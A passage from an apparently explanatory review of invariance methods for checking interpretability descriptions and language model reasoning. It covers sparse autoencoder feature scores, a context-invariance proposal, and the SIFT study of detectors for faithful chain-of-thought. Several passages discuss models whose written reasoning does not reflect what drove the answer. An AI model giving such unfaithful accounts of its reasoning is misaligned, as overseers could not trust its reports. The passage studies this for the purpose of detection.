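Rewording a description hardly mattered, but drawing new examples from the same texts nearly erased the differences between features. On either score, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. None of this was visible in the averages, and Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on four very different collections of text.

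A low ICC can also arise when the features are about equally well described, because their scores then vary little from one feature to another. In that case the scores may be fairly accurate, but ranking features by them is pointless. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed, so the result is mainly a warning about the scores, and a high score from one draw is weak evidence that a description is good.

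### Carrying a description to another domain

The first row of that table comes closest to testing environment stability. The four collections were the Pile (a mixture of sources), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and program code from GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues wrote new descriptions for each collection, so the row doesn't show whether a description written for one would hold on another. Some features may also be specific to one domain, but that can't fully explain why the scores disagreed, because they did so even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

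No published study seems to have systematically tested a fixed feature description across domains. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives two examples of what such a test might find. One feature is most active on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French translation, so a description that named only the concept would fail on French text. Another feature distinguishes Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description is "names of researchers and scientific authors".

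IRM's condition would suit this test well if the feature's activity replaced the label. Let $Y$ be whether the feature is active in a passage, and let $\Phi$ be whether the description applies to it. Among passages the description fits, the feature must then be active equally often in every domain. The same must hold among passages it doesn't fit. If the domains were Italian and Korean physics papers, the description "names of researchers" would fail, while "Italian names and topics" might pass. As in IRM itself, the description would also have to predict the feature's activity well, since an irrelevant description could meet the condition.

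The necessary judgements are easy to collect. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) already has a language model decide whether feature descriptions apply to texts from the Pile and from CivilComments, a set of online comments. A description that passed the test would be accurate about when the feature is active in those domains, but passing would not show whether the feature affects the model's answers.

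### Contexts as environments

In December 2026, Lopez-Paz proposed applying invariance to what a language model writes instead of to its internal features. An environment becomes a context in which someone asks a question, such as a persona, a discipline or a language. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer, and turn these into contexts.
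3. Collect an answer in each context, together with the model's written reasoning.
4. Ask the model what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
5. Optionally, train the model on the question and the common answer.

For a patient's symptoms, the contexts might be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the model's answers from these viewpoints have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. The existing method of self-consistency takes a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question in one context, which is closer to a test of resampling stability.

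Lopez-Paz expects this to succeed even though IRM had limited success with classifiers, because reasoning carries more information than a class label. The label "waterbird" doesn't show whether a classifier used the bird or the lake. A written answer can include the remark that the bird is unfamiliar but there is water behind it, which exposes the shortcut. If two answers disagree, the model can also look for the step where their reasoning diverged. The proposal is a sketch, and the paper reports no experiments.

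It also concedes that the written reasoning has to be faithful to the computation behind the answer. If the model relied on the lake but wrote about the bird's bill in every context, the common reasoning would be stable but wrong. The fourth step could even make this worse. If the model reported using the lake in only one of five answers, keeping only what the five had in common would remove that report.

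The other concession is that contexts of a single model are not independent sources, so they share any errors that come from its training text. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions in any one context. With independent errors, three contexts would all be wrong on 0.1% of questions. If half the errors come from the training text and recur in every context, all three are wrong on at least 5%, and adding contexts can't lower that figure. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to catch such errors.

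This weakness reflects a deeper difference from IRM, which compares predictions with true labels in each environment. The new procedure compares the model's answers only with each other, so it can show that an answer is stable across contexts but not that it is true.

### Whether anyone can check the reasoning

The requirement of faithful reasoning would be less of a problem if a detector could reliably check whether reasoning is faithful. *SIFT*, from October 2026, tested six such detectors, including its own, on 14,996 pieces of reasoning derived from 750 questions. It paraphrased the reasoning, translated it, or made other changes that should not affect whether it was faithful, and counted how often each detector's verdict flipped. It also retrained the detectors from different seeds to estimate how many flips would have happened without these changes.

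| Detector, by what it uses | AUC on familiar data | AUC in another language | Verdicts flipped | Share of flips due to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted cues | 0.82 | 0.59 | 31% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.57 | 28% | 30% |
| Internal activations | 0.79 | 0.62 | 25% | 30% |
| Features of the single case | 0.78 | 0.60 | 27% | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | 28% | 82% |
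| *SIFT* | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10% | 27% |

The paper concludes that random seeds cause over 80% of the instability, but its figures support that only for the attention-based detector. For the other five, about 70% of the flips came from the changes to the reasoning. Lopez-Paz's contexts would vary language and framing too, so these five detectors would be least dependable in the conditions where the proposal would use them.

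IRM also applies directly to *SIFT*'s own detector, because each piece of reasoning has a label (faithful or not) and each kind of change can serve as an environment. Removing the IRM penalty raised the detector's flip rate from 10% to 21%, which supports invariance training. Its lead over other detectors is less certain, because it declined to judge 51% of the cases while the others judged all of them. When *SIFT* and an ensemble of four ordinary detectors each judged 70% of cases, their overall scores did not differ significantly. *SIFT*'s headline score of 0.72 is also doubtful, because the paper's formula multiplies by the share of cases judged, which gives about 0.40.

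*SIFT* proves that a detector that uses only how a model's answers respond to a fixed set of edits must give the same verdict on any two models that respond identically, even if only one of them uses its written reasoning. Better training can't remove this obstacle. Steady verdicts can also be uninformative. The attention-based detector had the fewest verdict flips attributable to the changes, in 5% of cases, but when a change did alter whether the reasoning was faithful, its verdict moved in the right direction only 35% of the time.
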